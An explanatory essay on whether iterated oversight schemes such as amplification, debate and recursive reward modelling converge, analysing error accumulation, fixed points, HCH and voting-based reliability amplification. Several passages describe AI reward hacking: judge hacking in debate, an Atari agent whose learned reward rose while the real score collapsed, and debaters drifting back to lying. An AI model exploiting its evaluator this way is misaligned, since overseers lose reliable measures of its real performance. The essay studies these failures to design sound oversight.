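# Do iterated oversight schemes converge? Progress measures for amplification, debate, recursive reward modelling and distillation

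## The oversight schemes and what a progress measure would have to show

Iterated oversight schemes are methods for training AI systems on tasks that no person can carry out or check alone, such as designing a city's transit system or managing the security of a large computer network. Each scheme starts with something a person can supervise, then uses the product of each step to help supervise the next. The three best-known schemes, all published in 2018, are iterated amplification and distillation, debate, and recursive reward modelling. Researchers hope that these schemes can extend human judgement to tasks far beyond those people can supervise directly. But mistakes can also carry over from one step to the next, and if each step enlarges them a little, the final system may be worthless. Whether a scheme succeeds therefore depends largely on whether some quantity improves at every step,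 or at least worsens slowly enough that the final system is still useful.

### Three schemes and one question

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates debate with the question "Where should I go on vacation?", which can also illustrate the other two schemes.

Iterated amplification alternates between amplification and distillation. In the amplification step, a person answers a question with help from several copies of the current model. To plan a trip, the person might ask one copy which places are warm in February, another which of those fit the budget and another how long a passport takes, and then combine the replies. Splitting a question into subquestions whose answers settle it is called decomposition. The person and the copies together are slower than one copy but should give a better answer. In the distillation step, a fast model learns to produce that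 better answer without the subquestions, and then replaces the old model as the person's assistant. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start with a model that answers at random, so at first it learns only from the person. Once it can handle simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and the model learns those in turn. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate the person's choice of subquestions and does most of the coordinating.

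Debate replaces the cooperative team with a zero-sum contest. Two copies of a model give rival answers and take turns arguing before a judge, the human or weaker model whose verdict supplies the reward. In the vacation example, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument, not the full list of considerations. Irving and colleagues base the scheme on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, a debater does best by being honest, and once the model is trained, a user can take the opening answer without running the debate.

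Debate and amplification can need very different amounts of depth. To find the best of a thousand destinations, a debate needs only two statements if the judge can compare any two destinations, because a debater who names anything but the best loses to an opponent who names a better one. Amplification needs about ten layers of subquestions if the person compares two destinations at a time.

In recursive reward modelling, previously trained agents help the user evaluate a new agent's work. Suppose an agent writes a complete holiday plan, and the user has to score it but cannot check every connection and regulation. Agents trained earlier on narrower tasks look up the visa rules, compare prices and summarise the weather records, and the user scores the plan using their reports. The scores train a reward model, which then stands in for the user while the planning agent learns by trial and error.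 *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a chain in which agent A(k−1) helps the user evaluate agent A(k). The paper assumes that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. The user also has to divide up the evaluation so that no aspect is left out, because the new agent may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. For example, if nobody checks the cancellation terms, the winning plan may be cheap because nothing in it is refundable.

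Leike and colleagues consider whether the narrower agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next agent an important open question. They suggest that if one could bound how much these mistakes accumulate, the case for the whole hierarchy would resemble a proof by induction. One would show that the first agent has the desired property, then that each agent passes it on to its successor.

### Progress measures

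An inductive argument needs a property that carries over from each step to the next. A progress measure, which computer scientists call a potential function, assigns a number to each state of a process. Every step must provably move that number in one direction, or worsen it by no more than a known factor. In bubble sort, for example, the measure is the number of out-of-order pairs. The procedure swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, and each swap lowers the count by exactly one, so the procedure must stop. When the count reaches zero, the list is sorted.

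An oversight scheme would need both parts of that argument. The number has to move in the right direction at every step, and its final value has to mean that the scheme has reached the intended result. Plausible candidates are the share of questions a model gets wrong, the chance that an honest debater wins, or the average reward a policy earns (a policy is any rule for choosing what to do or say). None of these is guaranteed to improve, so each needs an argument that the step in question, whether a distillation, a debate or a new link in a chain of evaluators, moves it in the right direction.

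### Levels and rounds

Errors can build up across levels and across rounds, which are easy to confuse. A level is one step down the tree of subquestions within a single question, and a round is one pass of the training loop.

Errors can accumulate across levels even without training. Suppose the vacation question splits into three subquestions, each of those into three more, and each of those into three again, which makes 27 small questions at the bottom. If each small answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and a single wrong one spoils the final answer, then the final answer is wrong about 24% of the time, even if nobody makes a mistake combining the pieces. This error rate will be lower if the person can spot odd subanswers and higher if they split questions more finely.

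In each round, the distilled model falls slightly short of the system it imitates, and the next round's amplification starts from that model.

Iterated amplification links the depth of decomposition to the number of training rounds, which may explain why the two are confused. Christiano and colleagues carry out only one layer of decomposition per round and rely on the model's earlier training for everything below it, so ten rounds of training partly substitute for a ten-level tree. But error can stay under control across levels and not across training rounds, or the reverse. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose for a while to a debater that goes back to lying. Training could repeat this cycle even if a debate between two well-trained debaters would be sound at every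 level. Irving and colleagues know of no theory that explains why self-play, in which a model trains against itself, should settle stably on optimal play. Conversely, training can be stable while the arguments themselves are flawed, as with obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither debater can feasibly locate.

### How errors compound

A one-line model covers both cases. Let e(t) be the error after t steps, where a step is either a level or a round, and suppose that

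e(t+1) = a·e(t) + b.

Here a is the factor by which each step multiplies the existing error, and b is the new error each step adds. If the initial error is zero, the error after t steps is e(t) = b(1 − a^t)/(1 − a) when a ≠ 1. With b = 0.01, or one percentage point of new error per step, the results are as follows.

| Steps | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
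| 2 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 10.0% | 26.0% |

When a = 0.5, the error settles at b/(1 − a), which is 2%. When a = 1.2, it reaches about 26% after ten steps and passes 100% at the seventeenth, where the formula no longer describes an error rate and provides no guarantee. Halving b through more careful work at each step only delays the 26% mark from ten steps to a little over thirteen. The most important factor is whether a is below 1, meaning that each step shrinks the error it inherits.

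Even when a is below 1, the process can converge to a useless bound. With a = 0.99 and the same b, the error settles at b/(1 − a) = 100%.

The same is true outside the arithmetic, because a training loop can converge to a bad fixed point, meaning a bad policy that another round leaves unchanged. For example, a model might answer "Alaska" to every question about where to go, and also say, when asked, that Alaska is warm in February and within budget. A person who trusts those replies will conclude that Alaska is the best choice, and distillation will train the next model to say Alaska. The model already matches its training target exactly, so later rounds change nothing.

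*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) identifies the ideal limit of amplification by imitation as a fixed point called HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), which is in effect a vast tree of people who consult one another. Reaching it would take unlimited data, model size and training time. In Hubinger's analysis, the limit's safety depends heavily on which people are in the tree and what policy they follow. The limit can also fall short in ability if there is an obstruction, meaning that policies can be divided into two sets such that amplifying a member of the first never yields anything as good as a member of the second. A useful progress measure therefore has to track the distance to a right answer, because the distance to the current training target can fall to zero while the answers stay bad.

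### Policy iteration, where the argument works

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, has a textbook example of a fully satisfactory progress measure. The setting is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, a known reward for each action in each state, and known probabilities for the next state. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy in a state is the expected total discounted reward from following the policy from that state onward.

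Policy iteration alternates between computing the value of the current policy in every state and switching, in each state, to the action that would be best if the old policy were followed afterwards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) proves that this never lowers the value of any state, a result that goes back to Howard (1960).

Let V be the value of the old policy, and let T′V be the value of following the new policy for one step and then returning to the old one. The new policy picks the best action on the assumption that the old policy resumes afterwards, and the old policy's action was among the options, so T′V ≥ V in every state. T′ also preserves order, meaning that larger values for the next state give larger values for this one. Applying T′ to both sides therefore gives T′T′V ≥ T′V, so two steps of the new policy are at least as good as one, three are at least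 as good as two, and so on. The sequence rises to the value of following the new policy forever.

The second half of the argument shows that the process cannot stop at a suboptimal policy. If a round changes no state's value, the old value already satisfies an equation that only the optimal value satisfies, so every round raises the value of at least one state unless the policy is already optimal. Because there are finitely many policies, the process ends at the optimum, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that it typically takes five to ten rounds. Value iteration, a related but slower method, also has a progress measure, since each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ (the recurrence above with a = γ and b = 0). At γ = 0.99, however, it needs 459 passes to cut the error a hundredfold.

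All of this assumes exact values. A system that estimates them will sometimes switch to a worse action by mistake. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, let ε stand for the largest error in any state's estimated value. A round can then lower a state's true value, though by no more than 2γε/(1 − γ). The shortfall from the optimum, measured in the worst state, obeys

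e(k+1) ≤ γ·e(k) + 2γε/(1 − γ).

This is the earlier recurrence with a = γ and b = 2γε/(1 − γ). Dividing b by 1 − a gives the standard long-run bound on the loss, 2γε/(1 − γ)².

At γ = 0.99, each round adds up to 198ε of new error, and the total settles at no more than a hundred times that, or 19,800ε. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a policy's value must lie between 0 and 100. Estimates that are off by 0.01 then give a bound of 198, almost twice that range. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 point out of 100, the estimates would have to be accurate to about 0.00005.

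The bound is tight. Scherrer and Lesner show this with an example from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in which the states form a long row. Moving one state down the row carries no penalty, while staying put carries one that approaches 198ε per step in distant states when γ = 0.99. In each round, errors of size ε in two neighbouring states are enough that, in one particular state, staying looks as good as moving. A policy that breaks the tie the wrong way stays there forever, and the penalties add up towards 19,800ε. In the next round, the errors shift along by one and the policy gets stuck in the next state instead. This requires errors in exactly the wrong places, and random noise would usually do less harm. But random noise is a poor model of the errors when an agent searches for weak points in its evaluator, so the worst case deserves more weight in oversight than it might in ordinary control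 problems.

*Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) notes that the bound may improve by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), here a hundredfold, if the sequence of policies converges, so convergence helps but is not enough by itself. Scherrer and Lesner obtain a similar gain by keeping old policies and cycling through them. Cycling through every policy so far reduces the long-run factor from 19,800 to 198, and cycling through the last hundred reduces it to about 313. The version that keeps every policy has a good long-run guarantee, but its performance need not improve from one round to the next, even with exact values.

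### Expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero

The closest working analogues of iterated amplification come from board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration, which pairs a fast neural network, the apprentice, with a slow tree search, the expert. The apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, and in each one the search, guided by the apprentice, looks many moves ahead to find a better move. A new apprentice learns to imitate those moves and then guides the next round of search. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classifies the method as approximate policy iteration in which the improvement looks several steps ahead instead of one.

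Amplification has a large effect in Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board. A search guided by a trained network won 97% of games against the same search without one, whereas doubling the unguided search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56%. Anthony and colleagues found that the policy improved in each iteration, with little variation between five training runs. Their final player won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009, when each side used 10,000 search iterations per move.

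They also say that the speed of learning depends on how much stronger the search is than the apprentice that guides it, and on how closely the next apprentice matches the search. This can be read as a progress condition, though they don't present it as one. On this reading, strength rises in a round whenever the gain from amplification exceeds the loss from distillation. Nothing guarantees that the gain will be larger, but in Hex it was for as long as they trained.

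AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, applied the same loop on a far larger scale. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) explicitly describes the method as policy iteration, in which search improves the policy and the winners of self-play games are used to evaluate it. Training began from random play. After three days and 4.9 million games, the program beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It improved smoothly, without the oscillation or forgetting that earlier work had suggested. DeepMind (2017) described the gain in each iteration as small, which is consistent with the total gain coming from many iterations.

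A second run lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The program reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, while the network alone, without lookahead, reached 3,055. A 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time, and this gap was 2,130 points. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, says the run ended at a plateau, where the network could no longer meaningfully improve at predicting what the network plus search would do. By that account, the loop stopped because distillation could not improve the network any further, even though amplification still made play much stronger.

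The policy improvement theorem does not strictly cover AlphaGo Zero, because its values are a network's estimates. DeepMind compensated with a test. According to Anthony and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero switches to a new expert only if it defeats the current one. Such a test enforces progress by measurement when no proof is available. Anthony and colleagues did not use one in Hex, because the matches would have taken too much computing time and training went well anyway.

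### What goes missing without an external reward

Every safeguard in the Go example depends on the rules of Go, which determine the winner regardless of what the players believe. Iterated amplification has no such external objective, which Christiano and colleagues name as the key difference between their method and expert iteration. The standard for a good answer is defined only by how the person splits questions and combines the replies. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes expert iteration as reinforcing a training signal that already exists and amplification as building one from scratch.

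The proof for policy iteration compares the old and new policies by the same reward. Amplification lacks this fixed standard because the model learns from a system that contains the model, so the target changes from round to round. Christiano and colleagues call it a "moving target". A model can get closer to one round's target without getting closer to the truth. Amplification also lacks the natural error correction of Go, where a network that overrates a position will lose games from it, and those losses enter the next round's training data. A model that overrates Bali is corrected only if the person, or another copy of the model, notices.

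These schemes also lose the gate, the test that accepts a new version only when it beats the old one. Someone has to judge which version gave the better answer, and the schemes exist for questions where an unaided person cannot tell. The amplified system could judge instead, but then the test relies on the models it is supposed to test.

Debate and recursive reward modelling have a reward, and Irving and colleagues point out that AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, amounts to a debate in which the rules of Go take the judge's place. Unlike the rules of Go, a judge makes mistakes, so a debater or agent can earn reward by exploiting those mistakes instead of by being right, which is known as judge hacking. Leike and colleagues reproduce a small example from Atari games, in which researchers froze a learned reward model and trained a new agent against it. The learned reward rose over training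 while the actual game score collapsed, so anyone using the learned reward as a progress measure would have seen steady progress.

Training can work without an external reward. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic tasks, including finding the distance between two points in a network and applying a permutation many times over. The model trained only on answers that the amplified system produced, never on correct answers supplied from outside. It learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers, and it needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, where ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. This is evidence that the loop can be stable. However, a hand-written algorithm did the decomposing instead of a person, so human mistakes couldn't introduce new errors. The researchers could also compute the true answers,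 which let them confirm that the error was falling. They acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

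## Capability amplification: which abilities repeated amplification can reach

Without an external reward, amplification needs another definition of progress. Christiano proposed one in October 2016, two years before the amplification experiments. He defined a step that turns a policy into a better one, rather than defining a good policy outright, and asked how far repeating that step could improve a policy.

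If A is a model's policy, the amplified policy A⁺ is what a person produces with help from A and any other tools within a time limit. Christiano imagines a model that answers in a second and an amplification that takes up to a day. The first round can start from an empty policy ∅ that never answers, so ∅⁺ is what the person produces alone.

### Reachable policies and obstructions

Christiano's framework also has a policy class, which contains the policies fast enough to use, such as those a ten-layer neural network can implement, and a preference ordering over policies. A ⪰ C means that people would be at least as happy with A as with C in any situation likely to arise in practice. C is reachable from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, or if a chain of policies in the class leads from A to C and the amplification of each policy is at least as good as the next policy. This leaves room for distillation losses, because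 each policy may be somewhat worse than the amplification of the one before it.

An obstruction divides policies into a low set and a high set such that no low policy has an amplification at least as good as any high policy. No chain of amplifications, however long, can then lead from the low set to the high set. Such a chain would have a first high policy, and the low policy just before it would have an amplification at least as good as that high policy, which the definition rules out.

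The converse also holds. If C is unreachable from A, we can put A and everything reachable from A in the low set, and everything else in the high set. No low policy can then amplify to match a high one, because that would make the high one reachable. So every unreachable policy has an obstruction that explains why it can't be reached. Christiano wanted to find an amplification method that reaches many policies, and a matching obstruction proving that the method can't reach any others.

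### A potential function that proves a limit

Christiano also gives a numerical version. Let L be a function that assigns a number to each policy. L is an obstruction if, at some threshold, the policies on either side form a low set and a high set. (Some policies must lie above the threshold, because a threshold at L's maximum could trivially never be passed.) L works like a potential function in reverse, though Christiano doesn't call it one. In bubble sort, we can prove that the procedure finishes by finding a number that falls with every swap, whereas we can use L to prove that amplification never reaches certain results, because no step can push L past the threshold. Similarly, a chess bishop that starts on a light square can never reach a dark one.

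Even when L is an obstruction, the policies in it can improve in every round. Suppose that policies score between 0 and 100, that amplification turns a score of x into 20 + 0.75x, and that distillation is perfect. Starting from 0, the scores run 20, 35, 46, 55 and so on, reaching 75.5 after ten rounds. The score rises every round, but no policy below 80 ever amplifies to 80 or above, so L here is the set of policies that score below 80.

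*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) makes a similar argument about coding agents that rewrite their own scaffold, the program that surrounds a model and supplies its tools and instructions. Better scaffolds can expand the range of results an agent can reach, even if the model never changes. But if the model sets a fixed upper limit on quality, the gains must eventually shrink. Unlimited progress requires both gains that stay above some positive minimum and a quality measure with no maximum.

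### The human who encodes a random function

Christiano illustrates an obstruction with a person whose brain encodes a random function f, which assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. The only way anyone can find the value of f for a string is to read the string to the person, at one bit per second, and hear the answer. The amplification procedure lasts N seconds.

Let the low set contain every policy that someone could carry out with a table of f for strings of up to N bits. Amplifying a policy in this set gives another policy in the set. The table is enough to reproduce everything the model contributes, and also everything the person contributes, because nobody can read the person more than N bits in N seconds. But the table holds no information about f on strings of N + 1 bits, because each value of f is an independent coin toss. So L, the length of the longest strings on which a policy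 reliably gives f, can never exceed N bits for these policies, however often they are amplified.

With N = 3, for example, the table covers the 14 strings of one to three bits. A policy that guesses the values for the 16 four-bit strings has a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting them all right. If the procedure lasts a day, N is 86,400, roughly the number of bits in a 2,000-word essay. Lengthening the procedure raises the limit, but adding rounds, copies or computing power does not.

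Whether the limit matters depends on what f represents. If f is noise, nobody would prefer a policy that uses it, because other random bits would do just as well. If f encodes the person's values, Christiano thinks the loss is tolerable. A system could still learn that people want to avoid anything terrible, keep control of their machines and not fall behind competitors, and it could learn the details later by interacting with people. Learning the details later is less reassuring if the system acts much faster than people can correct it. The limit matters most if f encodes how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a rival system that uses f may outcompete one that doesn't.

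A scientist's trained intuition could be an f of this last kind. Christiano later replied that amplification doesn't have to recover facts a person absorbed from the world, because a good policy could learn them again from data. He sees the real test as whether a person who had never trained in the skill could still guide a tree of copies towards it.

The obstruction also depends on f having no pattern. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) studies a learner that questions a teacher about an unknown rule whose general form is known. In one example, the rule adds up some of the last three binary digits of a number and reports whether the total is odd, which allows eight possible rules. Three questions settle the answer for every number, however long, if none of their answers can be worked out from the others. For example, the answers for 3 and 5 already determine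 the answer for 6, so asking about 6 as well adds nothing.

Lu's procedure accepts a question only if earlier answers don't already settle it. Each accepted question adds one independent answer, and once there are three, the learner no longer needs the teacher. This measures progress towards a known endpoint, but it requires knowing the form of the rule in advance. Lu proves that no general method can extract the necessary information from the code of an arbitrary program.

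Lu also proves a limit much like Christiano's. An agent with an outside resource, such as a database, can solve only problems that some program with the same resource could already solve, however often the agent rewrites itself, including the part that does the rewriting. The proof is again a simulation, in which one fixed program stores the changing agent as data and runs each revision in turn. Lu places no bound on time or memory, so an agent may keep getting faster and more useful without crossing the limit.

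### Blind spots in repeated sampling

Repeated sampling is a simpler form of amplification, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and a selector picks the best one. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) analyses it with its own progress measure, a rank that falls as a partial solution nears completion. Every useful action lowers the rank by at least one, so a run of useful actions must finish within a known number of steps, and the chance of failure is at most the sum of the risks at each step.

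More samples and better selection reduce the risk at each step, but only down to what the researchers call a blind-spot floor, the share of cases in which the model has no chance of proposing a useful action. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. A single attempt solved 67.0% of them. At least one attempt was correct for 79.0% of tasks with eight attempts each, and for 79.2% with sixteen. A selector without access to the final tests achieved 76.4% with eight attempts. This plateau is weaker evidence of a floor than a proof would be, because some of the remaining tasks may have a small chance of success instead of none. A blind spot is also specific to one amplification method, so splitting up the task or giving the model new information might get past it.

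### The fixed point and its quality

Repeated amplification builds a tree. ∅⁺ is a person working alone, ∅⁺⁺ is a person who consults people working alone, and each further round adds a layer. The limit is HCH. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018; first posted in January 2016) defines it through a person called Hugh, who has a machine that answers each question exactly as he would if he had the machine.

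Christiano says that the sequence converges under some simple ergodicity assumptions, which he doesn't spell out. Roughly, the influence of the starting policy has to fade. One way to guarantee this is for people to ask only questions smaller than the one they received, down to questions of size 0, which they answer alone. After the first round, the answers to size-0 questions are final. After the second, so are the answers to size-1 questions, because they depend only on answers that no longer change. If distillation is perfect and people answer consistently, the size up to which answers are final rises by at least one per round. This size measures progress towards convergence but not whether the answers are true, since if Hugh believes that 7 × 8 = 54, the tree will settle on answers that use 54.

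Without such a rule, the definition can have many fixed points. If Hugh always passes his question on unchanged, any machine satisfies the definition, including one that answers "Alaska" to everything. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it raised a worse possibility, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. Christiano replied that HCH has a class of solutions unless the queries are well-founded, meaning that every chain of queries eventually ends. If one of the solutions is bad, he said, someone has to rule it out.

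*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a related theorem about a process that starts with a body of knowledge and repeatedly adds whatever can be derived from it with the available reasoning. The process settles at the smallest fixed point that contains the starting knowledge. That fixed point contains everything derivable and nothing more, so it excludes any claim whose only support is itself. But the theorem depends on knowledge accumulating, whereas a person who consults a new assistant may withdraw an earlier answer. Errors in the starting knowledge also carry through to what is derived from it.

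*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) illustrates the problem with a network that plays Go somewhat better the longer it runs. A second network learns to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 passes, then continues from there. If the original network can't improve indefinitely, this process can settle on a mediocre assessment of a position, with no outside result to correct it. Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. But he expects people to converge eventually on good enough answers, even if each has little time.

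### The relativity textbook

Christiano tests that expectation with a hard case. Copies of a person who has never encountered calculus, each working for a single day, must together write a very good textbook on general relativity. The natural approach is for at least one copy to learn the theory, but a day may be too short, whatever they read. The understanding would then have to be spread across many copies, none with all of it, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. If the idealised tree can't do this, training a system to imitate it won't produce one that can, however many rounds are run.

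In the same comments, cousin_it asked how much a tree could do with ten levels if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion people and three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass around pointers to other people's work, but he added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it objected that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

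Yudkowsky proposes a similar bottleneck. His agents live for a day, start with arithmetic and can master algebra by evening. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives and has no obvious everyday metaphor. He worries that they could do it only by mechanically operating a computer whose program none of them understands, so their good intentions would have no influence over what it did.

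Christiano answers that groups can divide up any knowledge that someone can write down formally, with each person responsible for one constraint of a theory. A critic might reply that each newcomer could spend the whole day absorbing what the others had found. Christiano suggested settling the matter by experiment, but the 2018 training experiments couldn't settle it because they used hand-written decompositions. Hubinger mentions flashes of insight as another ability that a tree of people might lack. Searching through many random ideas could perhaps replace these flashes, if the tree could judge the ideas safely.

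*Weak HCH accesses EXP* (Hubinger, 2020) proves that an idealised tree can solve any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, even if each person does only a modest amount of work. To find the state of a computation at step i, a person asks for the state at step i − 1 and a few nearby symbols, then applies one rule. This works even for a computation of 2^100 steps, because a step's number takes only about 100 binary digits to write. If people can also return to assistants they have already consulted, the tree can solve every problem that a computer program can decide at all.

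Yudkowsky worries about this kind of tree because nobody in it needs to understand the calculation. It would also be extremely slow to train. If each round settles the answers for only one more step, a computation of 2^100 steps takes about 2^100 rounds. The random function remains out of reach because the tree lacks information that extra computation can't supply.

### Abilities that no single number ranks

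The ordering A ⪰ C requires A to be at least as good as C in every likely situation, so many pairs of policies are incomparable. One may be better at law and the other at medicine. Christiano's informal description of a chain requires each policy to be "no better than" the amplification of the one before. Taken literally, this would let a chain jump from a lawyer to a brilliant doctor without anyone learning medicine, because the doctor is worse at law than the amplified lawyer and so is not better overall. The formal condition, A⁺ ⪰ C, prevents this by requiring the amplified lawyer to be at least as good as the doctor at medicine too.

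Even under the formal condition, a chain may need to pass through a policy that is worse than the amplification before it but responds better to further amplification. Reachability means only that a suitable chain exists. There may be exponentially many candidates for the next link, and no clear way to find the right one. Considering only the direct sequence A, A⁺, A⁺⁺ and so on would avoid this search, but reachability would no longer be transitive, so A could reach B and B could reach C without A reaching C. The exact match between unreachable policies and obstructions would also be lost.

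The difficulty disappears if amplification is monotonic, meaning that a better policy always has a better amplification. If A⁺ ⪰ B, then amplifying both sides gives A⁺⁺ ⪰ B⁺, so moving from A to B and then amplifying B never produces a better policy than amplifying A twice. The proof for policy iteration relied on the same property when it applied T′ to both sides.

Policies can also be compared by their average performance over the situations people expect, which makes every pair comparable but gives a weaker guarantee. A policy that scores 9 in law and 3 in medicine has a higher average than one that scores 5 in both, yet it would make a worse doctor. Training could therefore raise the average while medicine declined or stayed stuck behind an obstruction. Lu similarly argues that two outside resources can be incomparable in the problems they make solvable, and that their ordering is not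 an intelligence score.

In a sketch from 2017, Christiano treats capabilities as a lattice, a partial order in which any collection of levels has a lowest level that covers them all, called its supremum. For scores of (9, 3) and (5, 5), the supremum is (9, 5). He then argues that training can reach the limit of the underlying learning algorithm without ranking every ability on one scale. His argument has three conditions:

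- For every level short of the maximum, some agent below that level has an amplification above it.
- Amplification is monotonic.
- Training preserves whatever abilities the amplified system and the learning algorithm have in common.

Suppose a sequence of improving agents has a supremum below the algorithm's limit. By the first condition, some agent below the supremum has an amplification above the supremum. Once the sequence has passed that agent, the next amplification is also above the supremum, by monotonicity. Training keeps the resulting agent above the supremum, which is a contradiction because that agent belongs to the sequence. The earlier example, 20 + 0.75x, fails the first condition at 80.

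Christiano calls the argument informal and its notion of capability a leaky abstraction. The argument also has a gap when there is more than one skill. Suppose the scores in law and medicine both rise through 9, 9.9 and 9.99, so the supremum is (10, 10). The agent whose amplification crosses the supremum might be at (10, 5). No agent in the sequence reaches 10 in law, so the sequence never passes that agent. The argument works if each skill has finitely many levels, because a rising sequence then reaches its supremum. It still needs monotonicity, which may fail if people trust a more capable assistant even when it is wrong, so that amplification adds ability but reduces reliability.

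## Reliability amplification: whether errors shrink or multiply between rounds

Every extra agent adds another chance of failure, as with the 27 small questions in the vacation example. If a team has ten agents that each fail independently 1% of the time, and a single failure spoils the result, the team fails 1 − 0.99^10 of the time, or about 9.6%. If ten such teams form a larger team, it fails 63% of the time.

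In October 2016, Christiano proposed a companion step, reliability amplification, which turns a policy that usually works into one that works more often. In his model, an agent is benign with probability 1 − ε, meaning that it tries to do what its overseer wants. With probability ε it acts as an adversary, which is worse than making an ordinary mistake.

### Voting and the 1/300 threshold

The simplest form of reliability amplification comes from fault-tolerant computing, where engineers run three copies of a computation and take the majority answer. If each copy fails independently with probability ε, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies fail. That happens with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 3ε² when ε is small, so a 1% failure rate becomes about 0.03%.

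A team of ten agents fails with a probability of about 10ε, and a vote among three such teams fails with a probability of about 3(10ε)² = 300ε². If a new agent learns to imitate the result perfectly, one round changes the failure probability from ε to about 300ε². The error shrinks if it starts below about 1/300, or 0.33%, and grows if it starts above that.

| Rounds | Starting from 0.001 | Starting from 0.005 |
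|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.75% |
| 2 | 0.0027% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0.00002% | 8.5% |

The quantity 300ε works as a progress measure because each round squares it. If ε starts at 0.001, 300ε goes from 0.3 to 0.09 to 0.0081, and if ε starts at 0.005, it goes from 1.5 to 2.25 to 5.06. The factor a was constant in the earlier recurrence, e(t+1) = a·e(t) + b, but in this loop it is 300ε, so whether the error shrinks depends on its current size.

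Voting earlier helps a great deal. Suppose three copies vote on each of the ten subanswers, and the person then combines the ten winners. This takes the same thirty calls, but the failure rate is now 10 × 3ε² = 30ε², and the threshold rises to 1/30. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time improves to 0.075% in one round. Christiano's early code for the scheme also held the vote just before combining. However, voting on the subanswers can't catch mistakes in how the person combines them.

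Imperfect distillation makes the threshold stricter. If training adds a new failure rate b in every round, one round with team votes turns an error rate of ε into 300ε² + b. With b = 0.0005, the error rate settles at about 0.0006 if it starts below about 0.0027. If b is more than 1/1200 (about 0.00083), the error rate grows from any starting point, including zero.

These failures matter most when the new agent learns by imitation, because it then copies them. Christiano notes that reinforcement learning offers some protection. If an overseer gives bad scores 1% of the time, the expected reward for an action changes by only about 0.01, so an agent should still avoid anything the overseer strongly dislikes. But the agent may not learn to maximise that reward exactly, and amplification can multiply any failures that remain.

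### The exchange rate between ability and reliability

Christiano's voting scheme is more elaborate than a majority vote. Three agents talk for a while, and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If each agent is bad with probability ε, the chance that exactly one of the three is bad is about 3ε. Choosing at random among all three proposals would then pick the bad one a third of the time, leaving the failure rate at about ε. The scheme therefore improves reliability only if the good agents recognise good proposals better than chance.

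If the good agents always succeed, the error falls to about 3ε². Christiano thinks it more likely that they sometimes fail, in which case voting only divides the error by some constant. For example, if the bad proposal wins one time in twelve when there is one bad agent, the error falls to about ε/4.

Voting also costs ability, because the agents spend part of their time discussing and criticising proposals. Christiano asks when the two steps can together improve both properties. Let Δ be the ability that reliability amplification costs and R the factor by which it divides the failure rate. Let Δ′ be the ability that capability amplification adds and R′ the factor by which it multiplies the failure rate. The condition is

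Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

The left side is the ability gained per unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the ability lost per unit of reliability regained. The logarithms are there because the factors multiply when steps are repeated.

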